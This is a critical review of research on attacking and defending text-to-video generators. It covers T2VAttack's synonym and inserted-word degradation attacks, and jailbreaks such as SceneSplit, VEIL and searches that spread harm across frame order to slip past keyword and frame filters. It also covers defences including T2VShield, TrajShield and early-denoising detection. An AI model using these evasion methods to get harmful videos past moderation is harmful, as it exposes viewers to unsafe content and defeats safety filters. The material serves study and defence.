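*T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes two degradation attacks. One swaps words for synonyms, and the other puts a stray word in front of the prompt. The paper tests both on CogVideoX-2B, Open-Sora 1.2, the 13-billion-parameter HunyuanVideo, and ModelScope, an older model built on the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Both need only black-box access. A program scores the video from each prompt and uses the score to choose the next prompt. Users have no reason to sabotage their own prompts, so a real attacker would have to alter the text on its way to the model. Li and colleagues mention autocomplete plugins as a place this could happen with image generators.

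### What the search minimises

Call the original prompt $X$, the altered prompt $X'$ and the resulting video $G(X')$. The attack tries to solve

$$\min_{X'} f(G(X')) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(X,X') > \epsilon$$

Here $f$ scores the video, $g$ measures how similar the two prompts are, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity allowed. The original video's score is fixed, so minimising $f(G(X'))$ also maximises the drop in score. Li and colleagues measure prompt similarity in two ways. Semantic similarity is the cosine between the two prompts' vectors in a sentence-encoding model. Formal similarity is 1 minus the normalised edit distance, so changing one word in six gives about 0.83 if edits are counted by word.

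The semantic objective uses ViCLIP, a pair of encoders that give a video and a fitting description similar vectors:

$$f_s = \cos\big(E_t(X),\, E_v(G(X'))\big)$$

The text in this formula is always the original prompt, so a model can lose points even if it follows the altered prompt perfectly. ViCLIP's cosines are small even for good matches, so a cosine of 0.364 is reported as a score of 100. A score of 80.1 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.29, and 50.0 to about 0.18.

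The temporal objective uses optical flow, an estimate of how far the content at each pixel has moved between two frames. It adds up the flow intensity $\rho$ over all pairs of neighbouring frames:

$$f_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T-1} \rho\big(G(X')_\tau,\, G(X')_{\tau+1}\big)$$

Li and colleagues cap the result at 10 and rescale it to run from 0 to 100. The number of frames affects this score. On HunyuanVideo, unattacked videos averaged 35 with 17 frames and 72 with 49. The ModelScope and CogVideoX clips had 16 frames and the other two models' clips had 49, so the motion scores are useful for comparing prompts on one model but not for comparing models.

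### Swapping words for synonyms

The substitution attack begins by finding out which words matter. It takes out one word at a time, generates a video without it and records the fall in score as that word's importance:

$$s_i = f(G(X)) - f(G(X_{\backslash x_i}))$$

In an invented example, the video for "a panda cooking in the kitchen" scores 80. The score falls to 52 without "panda", 66 without "cooking" and 71 without "kitchen". These drops of 28, 14 and 9 are the words' importance scores, so the attack starts with "panda".

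The attack then looks up candidate synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. It discards function words, words too far from the original in meaning, and words of a different part of speech, then generates a video for each remaining candidate. If any candidates bring the semantic score below 50 (or the motion score below 10), it picks the one among them that keeps the prompt most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it goes on to the next most important word, up to a limit of three substitutions.

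For the panda prompt, the result was "a ailurus cooking in the kitchen". *Ailurus* is the genus of the red panda, a different animal from the giant panda, so it is debatable whether the prompt kept its meaning. Other examples are worse. On HunyuanVideo, "a car slowing down to stop" became "a railway slow down to end", and in another prompt "boxing" became "package". The model hasn't malfunctioned if it shows a railway when the prompt contains the word "railway". WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and the filters evidently let some wrong senses through. The average semantic similarity for motion attacks on HunyuanVideo was only 0.69.

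The attack stops once a video scores badly enough, so the choice of cut-off also affects the average drop. On ModelScope, the average drop was 24.4 points with the usual cut-off of 50 and 29.4 points with a cut-off of 30.

### Putting a stray word in front

The insertion attack adds one word to the front of the prompt and leaves the rest unchanged. It draws 64 random words from a vocabulary of 74,495, generates a video with each one, and keeps the word whose video scores lowest. One test prompt describes "a cyclist racing through a bustling city", and the attack put "diffuser" in front of it. It put "perforate" in front of a prompt about a fluffy panda eating in a restaurant.

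This procedure adds a single word and doesn't check how similar the new prompt is to the original. The one-word limit alone keeps semantic similarity around 0.9 in the semantic attacks. People can still tell what the prompt means, but they would surely notice the extra word in "diffuser a cyclist". Li and colleagues also tested a version that scrambles the letters of the added word to make it look more like a typing error. This version takes 16 more videos and does less damage, lowering Open-Sora's semantic score by 19.7 points instead of 30.1.

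The attack can also add a second word while generating the same number of videos. It tries 16 first words, keeps the best four and tries 12 second words with each, for a total of $16 + 4 \times 12 = 64$ videos. Adding two words lowered the semantic score on ModelScope by 29.8 points, compared with 25.1 for a single word.

### Results on four models

The test prompts came from the VBench benchmark and from GPT-4o. Li and colleagues ranked the prompts by how well each of the four models did on them. They kept the prompts that ranked high for all four models, which left 105 for the semantic attacks and 52 for the motion attacks. The table gives the average scores before and after each attack.

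| Model | Semantic score: original | Substitution | Insertion | Motion score: original | Substitution | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 81.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 45.2 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| CogVideoX | 79.8 | 52.7 | 55.1 | 83.6 | 29.3 | 20.7 |
| Open-Sora | 80.1 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 67.9 | 19.4 | 5.5 |
| HunyuanVideo | 83.0 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 72.1 | 36.6 | 42.2 |

Open-Sora did worst under insertion, with its semantic score falling by 38% and its motion score by 92%, which leaves almost no movement. By comparison, an older attack designed for image generators, which chooses changes by their effect on the text encoder, never lowered a semantic score by more than 3.3 points.

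Selecting the prompts this way makes the original scores unusually high. CogVideoX averages 65.5 on ordinary VBench prompts and 79.8 on the selected ones. If the original scores come from the same videos used to select the prompts, some of the drop would appear even without an attack, because a prompt chosen for one high-scoring video will usually score lower when the model generates another. Selection can't explain the whole drop, since Open-Sora scores 50.0 after insertion, far below its 68.4 on ordinary VBench prompts. The attack's effect on HunyuanVideo's motion score looks smaller when compared with unselected prompts, since the model scores 42.2 after insertion and averages 48.5 on the unselected prompts that GPT-4o wrote.

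### HunyuanVideo and prompt rewriting

HunyuanVideo lost the smallest share of its score under every attack in the table. The difference was small for synonyms, where HunyuanVideo's semantic score fell by 24.2 points and ModelScope's by 24.4. It was much larger for the insertion attack on motion, where HunyuanVideo lost 41% of its motion score and the other three models lost between 75% and 93%.

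Li and colleagues attribute HunyuanVideo's resistance to insertion to the language model that rewrites its prompts. A rewriter can remove "diffuser" as an obvious mistake but is less likely to correct a synonym that fits the grammar. This explanation fits the results, since HunyuanVideo is the only model on which insertion did less damage than substitution for both scores. But they overstate the effect when they say that rewriting "effectively neutralizes" insertion, because the semantic score still fell by 21.4 points. HunyuanVideo is also much larger than ModelScope or CogVideoX-2B and has a different text encoder, either of which could contribute to its resistance. Separating these causes would require comparing results with rewriting switched on and off.

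In *VARI*, Zhu, Chan and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with ordinary rewordings. They gave HunyuanVideo-1.5, a later model, each request in five wordings that a second language model had checked for equal meaning. They scored the videos on T2V-CompBench, which tests whether a video has the right objects, numbers, actions and positions. To make the model respond in the same way to equivalent wordings, they also generated 100,000 videos from 5,000 requests, picked out ones that met the request, and trained a version of the model to produce those videos from any of the five wordings. In a second round of training, they contrasted successful videos with failed ones.

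| Input and model | Average score | Worst of five wordings | Best minus worst | Requests where some wordings pass and others fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, standard model | 47.7 | 44.5 | 4.9 | 11.1% |
| Rewritten, standard model | 57.6 | 53.1 | 6.9 | 7.6% |
| Original wording, retrained model | 52.1 | 49.5 | 2.8 | 4.4% |
| Rewritten, retrained model | 59.9 | 56.3 | 4.6 | 4.1% |

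Rewriting raised the worst score by almost nine points, but it also widened the gap between the best and worst wordings. Each wording gets its own rewrite, and one rewrite may add details that another leaves out. Retraining narrowed the gap, and the two methods worked best together. However, none of these wordings came from an attacker. Rewriting looks like a useful defence against stray words, but its effect on a search that includes the rewriter is less certain, because such a search would keep only the words that survive rewriting.

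### Which words, and where

Li and colleagues tested the position of the edit on ModelScope only. Inserting a word at the front lowered the semantic score by 25.1 points. The drop was 23.3 points when the word was inserted before the most important word, 21.6 in the middle, 21.1 at a random position and 20.0 at the end. The front may work best because ModelScope's text encoder, CLIP, processes text from left to right, so an inserted word can change the vectors of later words but not earlier ones. The encoder in CogVideoX and Open-Sora works in both directions, so the front may have no advantage there.

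Position matters much more for deletion. Removing the most important word lowered the score by 21.8 points, while removing the first word lowered it by 2.4. Swapping two words had little effect at any position. Adding one word can therefore do as much damage as removing the subject of the sentence, at least after a search through 64 candidates.

Li and colleagues compared the most effective inserted words with the whole vocabulary and found that nouns were overrepresented in the semantic attacks, and both nouns and verbs in the motion attacks. Nouns name things that a model can draw. The attack put "murrelet", a small seabird, in front of a prompt about a koala playing the piano. If the seabird appears in the video, the score falls because it measures how well the video matches the original prompt, which doesn't mention a seabird. Some of the measured damage may therefore be the model following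 the altered prompt. Comparing the video with the altered prompt as well would show how much, because a video that matches neither prompt is evidence of a real failure.

### The cost of 64 videos

Each of the 64 tries requires a complete video. Li and colleagues say that HunyuanVideo can take up to 50 minutes to generate one at its highest quality. At that rate, attacking a single prompt takes

$$64 \times 50 = 3{,}200 \text{ minutes} \approx 53 \text{ hours}$$

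The T2VAttack experiments took less computation per video because they used two-second clips at 512×320 and 25 denoising steps. The insertion attack still required about 10,000 videos per model to cover all 157 prompts. Substitution required fewer, averaging about 34 videos per prompt on ModelScope. At 50 minutes per video, that would take 29 hours per prompt.

An attacker could save time by searching for a word with short, small clips, but that word might not work on a full-size video. On a commercial service, 64 nearly identical prompts in a row would also be easy to notice. The attack therefore makes more sense for testing a model than for sabotaging one user's video, unless the same word also works on many other prompts.

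### Is it the word or the luck of the draw?

A video also depends on the seed, the number that determines the starting noise. *Does Semantic Noise Initialization Transfer from Images to Videos?* (2026) notes that different seeds can produce large differences in content and motion from a single prompt. *Anchored Video Generation* (2025) reports that, with a 5-billion-parameter Wan model, scores varied about nine times as much between seeds in ordinary text-to-video generation as between different starting images in the paper's own method.

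Li and colleagues describe no control for variation between seeds. If each of the 64 videos started from its own noise, the attack would find a bad one even if the added words did nothing. For normally distributed scores, the worst of 64 draws lies about 2.3 standard deviations below the average. If the standard deviation between seeds were 10 points, the score would drop by 23 points, about as much as in the insertion attack on ModelScope. Using the same noise for all 64 videos would remove the effect of the seeds, but not the effect of selection, because any small change to the text alters the video somewhat and the attack picks the worst result.

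On ModelScope, the drop grew with the number of tries, from 11.9 points with 8 tries to 16.7 with 16, 20.3 with 32 and 25.1 with 64. Each doubling added about four or five points. Extending this trend back to a single try gives a drop of roughly zero, so a typical random word probably does little harm.

Another comparison supports this conclusion. Replacing the first word with a random one lowered the score by only 4.0 points, while inserting a random word before it lowered the score by 25.1. Most of the test prompts begin with "a", so the two edits produce almost the same text ("murrelet koala bear" and "murrelet a koala bear") and should do similar damage. The most likely reason for the gap is that only the insertion had 64 tries.

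Zhu and colleagues used the same starting noise for all five wordings of a request, so their results allow a rough estimate of how much selecting the worst wording could lower scores without an attacker. The worst of the five scored 7.0 points below the average on their version of VBench and 2.7 points below on T2V-CompBench. If the scores are normally distributed, the worst of 64 equivalent wordings would score about 14 and 5 points below the average. Insertion lowered HunyuanVideo's semantic score by 21.4. Selection could plausibly account for a good part of that drop but probably not all of it, though this is only a rough guide because the scores and model versions differ.

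The excess of nouns among the words that produced the lowest scores is the best evidence that the words themselves matter. If those scores were just bad luck, the words would be a random sample of the vocabulary. Luck is also unlikely to explain the near-total loss of motion on Open-Sora, which is an average over 52 prompts chosen for their movement.

Two further experiments would settle most of this. One is to generate 64 videos from the unaltered prompt with different seeds and report the worst score as a baseline for the attack. The other is to generate videos with new seeds, both with and without the word the attack selected. If the damage disappears, a user could avoid the attack by generating the video again. A second scoring model would also help, because the search uses the same score that measures its success and may find videos that ViCLIP scores incorrectly. Zhu and colleagues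 avoided this by using different scores to select their training videos and to report results.

### When the moving object has shrunk

Li and colleagues found that some attacks on CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo lowered the motion score by making the moving object smaller or reducing background movement, so a low score doesn't always mean a still video.

An attack can greatly lower the average flow just by making the subject smaller. Suppose a running dog covers 40% of the picture and moves 10 pixels per frame against a still background. The flow averaged over all pixels is 4. If the dog is half as tall and half as wide, it covers 10% of the picture, and running at the same pace relative to its body, it moves 5 pixels per frame. The average falls by 87.5%, to 0.5. Removing a camera pan also lowers the score a lot, even if the subject moves exactly as before, because a pan moves every pixel. Tracking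 the subject and dividing its movement by its size would be a better measure of whether it has stopped.

The evidence that the attack can freeze a scene is better on ModelScope. Li and colleagues added a second term to the motion objective, which rewards similarity to a frozen version of the original video made by repeating its middle frame. The strongest setting raised the motion score from 3.4 to 6.8 and the attacked video's similarity to the original from 67.0 to 86.2 out of 100. A successful attack should produce a nearly motionless video that still resembles the original. The shrinking occurred on the two models that kept the most motion under attack, so their remaining motion scores of 20 to 42 are the hardest to interpret.

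### What the scores say about the inside of the model

Li and colleagues attribute the semantic weakness to the difficulty of aligning text with many frames at once. But their experiments measure only the finished videos, and several internal causes could produce the same scores. The added word may change the vectors of its neighbours in the text encoder, or it may take cross-attention weight from the other words. The text may also reach the video tokens intact, and the damage may happen later, in the layers that connect the frames.

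A more specific possible explanation for frozen videos comes from *MEDUSA*, an attack on image-to-video models that adds noise to the input image to stop the motion. According to its analysis, a static video goes with a temporal attention matrix of rank 1, in which every row is a multiple of a single row. Because the attention weights in each row add up to one, all the rows must be identical. Each frame then takes in the same mixture of information from the other frames, so that layer does nothing to make the frames differ. This fits with the experiment by Liu and colleagues in which a uniform temporal map, a special case of rank 1, made videos almost static.

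It is unknown whether a stray word in a text prompt has the same effect. ModelScope and Open-Sora 1.2 would be good models to test, because both have separate temporal layers and their videos lost nearly all motion under the insertion attack. Recording the temporal attention for the same prompt with and without the added word, from the same starting noise, would show whether the attention rows become more alike and at which denoising step that begins.

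## Jailbreak prompts and harm visible only in motion

The prompts in T2VAttack are harmless, so a safety filter should not block them. A jailbreak prompt has to pass any filter on the text and still be clear enough for the video model to follow, and the resulting video has to pass any filter on the output. These requirements can conflict, because wording obscure enough to pass a text filter may also be too obscure for the model.

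### Ways around the filters

*T2V-OptJail*, a 2025 paper, automates the search for jailbreak prompts by treating it as an optimisation problem with two goals: the prompt must get past the filters, and both the prompt and the resulting video must keep the meaning of the original unsafe request. Text filters are vulnerable to this search because people can word the same idea in countless ways, and an attacker needs only one wording that the filter misses and the video model understands. In tests on open and commercial models, the search improved the attack success rate by 11.4% over the best earlier method when GPT-4 judged the videos, and by 10.0% when people did.

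Other attacks use indirect wording. The prompt never names the forbidden content but implies enough for the model to fill in the rest from what it has learned about how scenes usually look. A filter that searches the text for forbidden content therefore finds little. *VEIL* (Ying et al., 2025) tested such an attack on seven models and reported a 23% improvement in average success rate on the commercial ones.

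A request can also spread the harm over time. SceneSplit, the attack in *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy*, divides a harmful story into several scenes that are each harmless. It exploits filters that check the parts of a request or video but not the whole.

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both of these attacks on OpenAI's Sora 2 in *TrajShield*, a paper about a defence. SceneSplit succeeded 93.3% of the time and VEIL (called SPARK in the paper) 95.1%. Undisguised unsafe prompts from T2VSafetyBench succeeded 90.7% of the time on the same model, so the high success rates are almost no evidence of the attacks' strength.

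### A filter that ignores order

In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that hiding harm in a sequence takes no effort for some requests, whereas SceneSplit uses carefully built prompts.

Cao and colleagues tested two kinds of filter that video services could adopt from image generation. The first blocks prompts that contain words from a list. The second checks frames with Q16, a classifier built on the image-and-text model CLIP. It scores 8 of a video's 97 frames and blocks the video if any score exceeds 0.45. They set this threshold so that the filter would block 5% of a sample of harmless clips.

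If the checker scores every frame, its score for a video $V$ with frames $f_1, \dots, f_T$ is

$$b(V) = \max_{1 \le t \le T} s(f_t)$$

where $s$ is the score of a single frame. A maximum doesn't depend on order. If three frames score 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, the video scores 0.30 however they are arranged. Suppose a video is harmful only because of the order of its frames, and a shuffled version is harmless. Any threshold that lets the shuffled version through must also let the harmful one through. The same is true of a checker that averages the frames' vectors before classifying them. It is not strictly true of a checker that samples 8 frames, because shuffling can change which frames it samples.

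The proof doesn't cover video encoders that receive information about frame order, so Cao and colleagues tested one, X-CLIP, on 168 real clips of people in action. They measured how often an ordered clip scored higher than a shuffled one (the AUC). X-CLIP's AUC was 0.499, where guessing gives 0.5. At least on these clips, a video-level filter built on X-CLIP would need more compute but be no better at detecting order.

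### How much gets through

The requests came from two T2VSafetyBench categories. In the 52 "sequential action" requests, the harm comes from a series of innocent-looking stages. In the 71 "coherent contextual" requests, it comes from a link between elements that are harmless on their own. Cao and colleagues submitted each request in four forms: the benchmark's wording, a paraphrase, a version split into scenes, and a prompt found by an automated search for ones that would get harmful videos past the frame checker. For each prompt, they generated four videos with LTX-Video, an open model, using different starting noise.

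A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then read eight frames of each video in order and scored its harm from 0 to 100. A video counted as a success for the attacker if it scored above 50 and passed the frame checker. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Wording | Sequential action: videos that succeed | Sequential action: requests with at least one success in four | Coherent contextual: requests with at least one success in four |
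|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own | 12.5 | 32.7 | 0.0 |
| Paraphrase | 8.2 | 28.8 | 2.8 |
| Split into scenes | 12.0 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| Automated search | 16.3 | 44.2 | 4.2 |

With unmodified wording, about a third of the sequential requests got a harmful video past the filters. The word list blocked only 4.0% of the unmodified prompts because the benchmark uses euphemisms for these two categories. Because the percentages are shares of all the videos, including those in which LTX-Video produced nothing harmful, the filters' miss rate on the harmful videos alone must be higher.

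Cao and colleagues conclude that exposing this weakness doesn't require prompt engineering. Their results support that but don't show that prompt engineering is useless. Over all 123 requests, the search succeeded on 18 where the plain wording failed, and the plain wording succeeded on 9 where the search failed. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The search had the highest rate in every column, so a larger experiment might well confirm an advantage. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to settle the question.

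The exact rates are also uncertain because the threshold depends on only 30 harmless clips. Resampling those clips gave thresholds from 0.28 to 0.88, and over that range the rate for the plain wording, originally 32.7%, varied from 27% to 62%.

With one attempt per request, the plain wording succeeded on 29% to 46% of sequential requests on four other open models, including Wan2.1 and two sizes of CogVideoX. LTX-Video had a similar success rate, but with more than one attempt per request. With one attempt, its rate was 12.5%, so the other models produced such videos roughly two to four times as often, though each was tested on only 40 requests.

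The coherent contextual requests almost never succeeded on LTX-Video, but this may be because the model could not depict the links that these prompts describe. The result may not hold for stronger generators. Zou and colleagues tested the same category on six commercial models and judged 72% of the videos unsafe on average, although they did not require the videos to pass a frame checker, so their figure is not directly comparable with the success rate on LTX-Video.

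### Separating motion from missed frames

A harmful video can also pass the frame checker because the unsafe frame was not one of the eight it sampled. Cao and colleagues regenerated all 107 successful videos from the four wordings, using the same starting noise, and scored each video's 97 frames. In 35 videos, they found a frame that the checker would have blocked. The other 72, about two thirds, passed on every frame. Counting only videos that passed on every frame, the plain wording still succeeded on 25% of the sequential requests.

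Q16 could also just be bad at assessing single images. To test this, Cao and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL the frames of 29 such videos one at a time, and it flagged 24% of the videos. The 76% miss rate is probably too high, because they asked whether the image by itself showed an unsafe action "that emerges only from the SEQUENCE of frames", which a single image can hardly do. Asking simply whether the image was unsafe would have been a fairer test.

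The best evidence comes from human ratings. Cao and colleagues prepared 61 videos that had passed the frame checker and 64 harmless ones in five forms each. Each of the 110 participants saw only one form, so nobody could recognise a clip from an earlier version. Participants rated how strongly each item showed the harm in question, and a rating above 50 out of 100 counted as a vote to block it.

| What participants saw | Harmful videos blocked (%) | Harmless videos blocked (%) |
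|---|---|---|
| Video in order | 70.6 | 5.0 |
| Eight stills in order | 59.8 | 4.6 |
| Shuffled video | 16.0 | 4.6 |
| Reversed video | 12.9 | 5.0 |
| One frame | 9.8 | 4.6 |

The reversed video is the most useful comparison because it contains exactly the same frames as the original and still moves smoothly, whereas a shuffled clip jumps about, which might confuse viewers. The reversed video still lost most of its apparent harm. Participants received the same description of the harm as the model, so the low figure for single frames has the same problem as before. That problem can't explain the result for reversed videos, because they are also sequences.

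Eight stills were nearly as effective as the full video. Most of the harm in these clips therefore lies in the order of events rather than in fine details of movement, and a moderator may not need to process every frame to recognise it.

Participants agreed with the model on 87% of the ordered videos it had judged harmful. Adjusting for this lowers the rate for the plain wording on sequential requests from 32.7% to 28.5%.

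### The seed problem in jailbreak searches

The experiment also measured how much lucky starting noise inflates a search's success rate, which could only be estimated for T2VAttack. When Cao and colleagues scored the search on the same noise it had used for selection, it succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 11.7% for the plain wording. With new noise, the rates fell to 7.5% and 5.3%.

If each video has a 7.5% chance of success, a search through 13 candidate prompts would find at least one success 64% of the time, even if no prompt were better than the others. Cao and colleagues did not rerun T2V-OptJail, but they suspect that this effect somewhat inflates its reported success rates of 55% to 69%.

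Selection explains only part of the drop in their own experiment, because the plain wording involves no selection and its rate also fell by more than half, from 11.7% to 5.3%. The first figures came from 60 requests and the second from 123, so the first set was probably easier. A fairer summary is that the search was four times as successful as the plain wording on the seed it used and 1.4 times as successful on new seeds.

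### Checking frames in order

The proposed remedy is a moderator that takes frame order into account. Cao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL the frames in sequence, and its scores separated harmful clips from their own shuffled versions with an AUC of 0.74. Checking single frames gave 0.50, and human ratings gave 0.84.

This shows that the order of the frames contains a usable signal. It doesn't show that the moderator works, partly because the same model had already selected the clips as harmful, which makes the test partly circular. A real service would also need to distinguish harmful videos from ordinary ones, rather than from shuffled copies of themselves, and the consequences of mistakes in that task are unknown. The model flagged none of the 64 harmless clips, which is encouraging, but those came from harmless prompts and may not have closely resembled the harmful ones. A harder test would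 compare a video of someone lighting a candle with one of someone starting a house fire.

An attacker can also adapt to the detector. When the search rewarded videos that stayed harmful after shuffling, the detector's AUC fell to 0.52. But harm that survives shuffling must be visible in individual frames, where the ordinary checker can find it. With both the detector and the checker in place, the attacker succeeded about 30% of the time.

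### What outsiders know about commercial filters

Cao and colleagues tested reconstructed filters because outsiders can't observe the filters a commercial service runs. The keyword list and frame checker are publicly documented tools for image generators, but a video service may use something better or have added a video-level check.

Success rates on commercial services are only indirect evidence, and those for Kling, a Chinese service, vary widely between studies. In T2VSafetyBench, GPT-4o judged 30.0% of Kling's videos unsafe. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found 75.5% in *T2VShield*, and Zou and colleagues found 51.4% for Kling 2.1. All three teams took prompts from the same benchmark, but they selected different ones and ran them at different times. Differences in the prompts, the model or the service's filters could each explain the gap.

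Screening prompts against a keyword list before they reach a service helps only slightly. In Zou and colleagues' tests, it lowered the success rate of openly unsafe prompts on Sora 2 from 90.7% to 82.4%. Toxic-BERT, a classifier of toxic text, lowered the rate to 68.3%, and giving a language model a general instruction to make the prompt safe lowered it to 51.6%.

### T2VShield: rewriting the prompt and checking the video

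T2VShield, published as a preprint in 2025 and in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2026, rewrites the prompt before generation and checks the video afterwards. It needs no access to the generator's weights, so a company could use it with a video generator that someone else runs. The figures below are from the preprint.

A vision-language model, normally LLaVA-7B, rewrites the prompt in stages. It states what the prompt literally describes and what its author seems to want. It then lists the risky elements and how to remove each one, and writes a safer version. Finally, it checks that version and refuses the request if any risk remains.

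T2VShield guides the rewriting with examples retrieved from a collection of 717 harmful and 143 harmless clips with descriptions. It finds harmful examples close to the prompt, then pairs each with a harmless example that has similar text and images. The pairs show the model roughly where the boundary between harmful and harmless content lies.

T2VShield checks each generated video as a whole, in pieces of about 15 frames, and in pieces of about 5. For each piece, an image classifier looks for unsafe frames, and a vision-language model writes a caption that a text classifier checks. A single positive result blocks the whole video. The captions could in principle describe harm that depends on the order of frames, which the image classifier can't detect. Testing T2VShield on Cao and colleagues' clips would show whether the captions do so reliably.

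| Model | Success rate without T2VShield | With T2VShield |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | 55.6% | 22.4% |
| Open-Sora | 52.9% | 17.2% |
| Pika | 31.3% | 14.7% |
| Luma | 28.7% | 14.2% |
| Kling | 75.5% | 9.1% |

These figures come from GPT-4o, and human ratings were close to them. On Open-Sora, for example, people put the rate at 56.0% without the defence and 19.6% with it. T2VShield did less well in a later test by another team. *SafeCA* (2026), a paper about a competing defence, reports that 29.7% of attacks on T2VSafetyBench still succeeded against T2VShield.

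Most of the benefit seems to come from the retrieved examples. In a separate comparison on Open-Sora, the rate was 51.1% with a simple rewrite by LLaVA. Reasoning in stages lowered it to 44.7%, adding examples reduced it to 29.7%, and adding the video check brought it to 22.4%. That last figure and the 17.2% in the table are both for the full system on Open-Sora and should match, so differences of about five points between versions may mean little.

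T2VShield also cut CogVideoX's rate from 47.8% to 12.3% on 50 prompts from SafeWatch. But the retrieved examples also come from SafeWatch, which may have given T2VShield an advantage over the other defences in that test.

The preprint compares T2VShield with retraining the generator, which can look far more effective. Training CogVideoX to answer unsafe prompts with a warning screen cut the attack success rate to zero, but it also roughly halved the match between harmless prompts and their videos, from 0.299 to 0.145 on a CLIP-based score. The same training on Open-Sora left an attack success rate of 34.3%, so neither the gain in safety nor the weaker match on harmless prompts was predictable.

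T2VShield adds about 17 seconds per video on an H100 graphics processor. This delay is small for a large model that can take many minutes to generate one video, but noticeable on a fast service.

Liang and colleagues tested 300 harmless prompts and found video quality almost unchanged. They measured how well the videos matched the prompt, how smooth they were and how closely they resembled real footage, but not how often the system refused. This matters because the defence can refuse at the prompt stage and again after generation, where one suspicious five-frame piece is enough, so it has many chances to block something harmless. If the averages exclude refused requests, the quality scores could stay the same even if the system refused one harmless request in ten.

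### TrajShield: predicting where a prompt leads

TrajShield works only on the prompt and tries to predict what will happen in the video. A prompt about a heated argument contains nothing forbidden, but a model that has to fill several seconds with plausible events may turn the argument into a fight. Zou and colleagues call this temporally emergent risk. It differs from a disguised request because the user may not have wanted violence.

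A language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, first separates the prompt into a fixed scene (people, place and style), a sequence of three states (beginning, middle and end) and the user's general purpose. If the prompt doesn't specify how the action develops, the language model fills in the likely course.

It then scores each state for three kinds of risk. Content risk is whether the state is harmful by itself, transition risk is whether the change from the previous state is an escalation, and prospective risk is whether the action would become harmful if it continued. The score of state $k$ is the highest of the three:

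$$r_k=\max\left(r_k^{(c)},\,r_k^{(t)},\,r_k^{(p)}\right)$$

Here is an example with invented scores and a threshold of 0.5.

| State | Content | Transition | Prospective | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people argue | 0.1 | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| They shout and move closer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| One pushes the other | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

TrajShield flags the middle state, whereas a check of content alone would flag only the last. It keeps everything before the flagged state and rewrites the action from there, for instance so that the two people keep their distance. If no state exceeds the threshold, TrajShield sends the prompt to the generator unchanged.

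Pornography rates fell from 77% to 14% on average, so in practice the language model must change explicit descriptions of naked people, although in principle rewriting leaves the description of the scene fixed.

Zou and colleagues tested six commercial models with 50 openly unsafe prompts in each of T2VSafetyBench's 14 categories. The table gives the success rates before and after the defence.

| Model | All categories | Sequential action only |
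|---|---|---|
| PixVerse 5.5 | 70.0% → 15.6% | 62% → 18% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 68.9% → 18.1% | 54% → 12% |
| Kling 2.1 | 51.4% → 17.6% | 28% → 12% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 69.9% → 18.3% | 56% → 12% |
| Veo 3.1 | 70.3% → 16.0% | 66% → 18% |
| Sora 2 | 90.7% → 20.9% | 92% → 14% |

The rate fell from 66.6% to 14.3% on average across the three categories in which harm develops over time, a slightly larger relative reduction than across all 14 categories (70.2% to 17.8%). A text-based defence can therefore stop much of the harm that a frame checker would miss. It works differently from Cao and colleagues' remedy, and the two could be used together.

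Jailbreaks did little better than plain requests against TrajShield. SceneSplit, VEIL and two attacks carried over from image models succeeded about 6% to 21% of the time with the defence in place. Ying is an author of both VEIL and TrajShield, so the defence's designers knew at least one of the attacks well. None of these attacks adapted to TrajShield. A search that repeatedly tested prompts against the rewriter would be a harder test, as a similar search was for the order-aware detector.

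In tests on Kling, TrajShield without its final rewriting step did worse than no defence at all. The rate for sequential action was 64%, compared with 28% with no defence, and the rate for coherent contextual harm was 72%, compared with 42%. A likely explanation is that the earlier steps spell out a harmful course of events that the prompt had left vague, and that some of this text then reached the generator. If so, TrajShield would also be worse than no defence whenever the final step failed in use, and a service using it should block the request when that happens.

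The success rate also depends on the language model. On Kling, the rate for gore varied from 16% to 42% across five language models, and none was best in every category.

With TrajShield, the match between prompt and video on 300 harmless prompts barely changed for PixVerse and Sora 2 and fell slightly for Veo, from 0.717 to 0.701. TrajShield rewrites prompts instead of refusing them, so its false positives are unnecessary changes to harmless stories. The average match score is a weak test for these changes, because a video that turns a fight scene into a tense conversation still shows the right people in the right place. The paper doesn't report how often such changes occur or how much delay the extra language model calls add.

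Three states may be enough for a clip of a few seconds, but Zou and colleagues expect them to be too coarse for longer or more complicated videos. TrajShield also never examines the finished video, so it can't correct a wrong prediction about what the generator will do. T2VShield does examine it, but only after the service has generated the whole video.

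## Latent Variable Defense: detecting unsafe video early in denoising

*Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (Pang, Xiong and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) describes Latent Variable Defense (LVD), a detector that checks rough previews of a video during the early denoising steps and stops the generation if they look unsafe. LVD does not change the model's weights, but it needs the model's intermediate results, so only whoever runs the model can use it.

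### A dataset of unsafe generated videos

The prompts came from two collections made for testing image generators. Together they hold 5,607 prompts, 500 from the anonymous forum 4chan and the rest from Lexica, a website for image prompts. Pang and colleagues ran them through MagicTime, an open model for time-lapse video, and had 2,112 videos left after removing duplicates and poor results.

To identify the kinds of unsafe content in these videos, the researchers averaged the CLIP vectors of each video's frames and used the averages to sort the videos into 23 clusters. Three of them described ten videos from each cluster, then merged the harmful clusters into five categories: distorted or weird, terrifying, pornographic, violent or bloody, and political. Averaging ignores the order of the frames, so this method was unlikely to find a category for harm that exists only in a sequence of events.

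Pang and colleagues recruited 600 people online, of whom 403 passed an attention check. Each rated 30 videos, and every video had at least two raters. This left 937 videos labelled unsafe, many of them in several categories: 590 were distorted, 579 terrifying, 445 pornographic, 204 violent and 39 political. The distorted category includes twisted faces and misshapen objects. Few safety policies forbid these, and they may just be failed generations. A detector could therefore score well partly by recognising distorted images.

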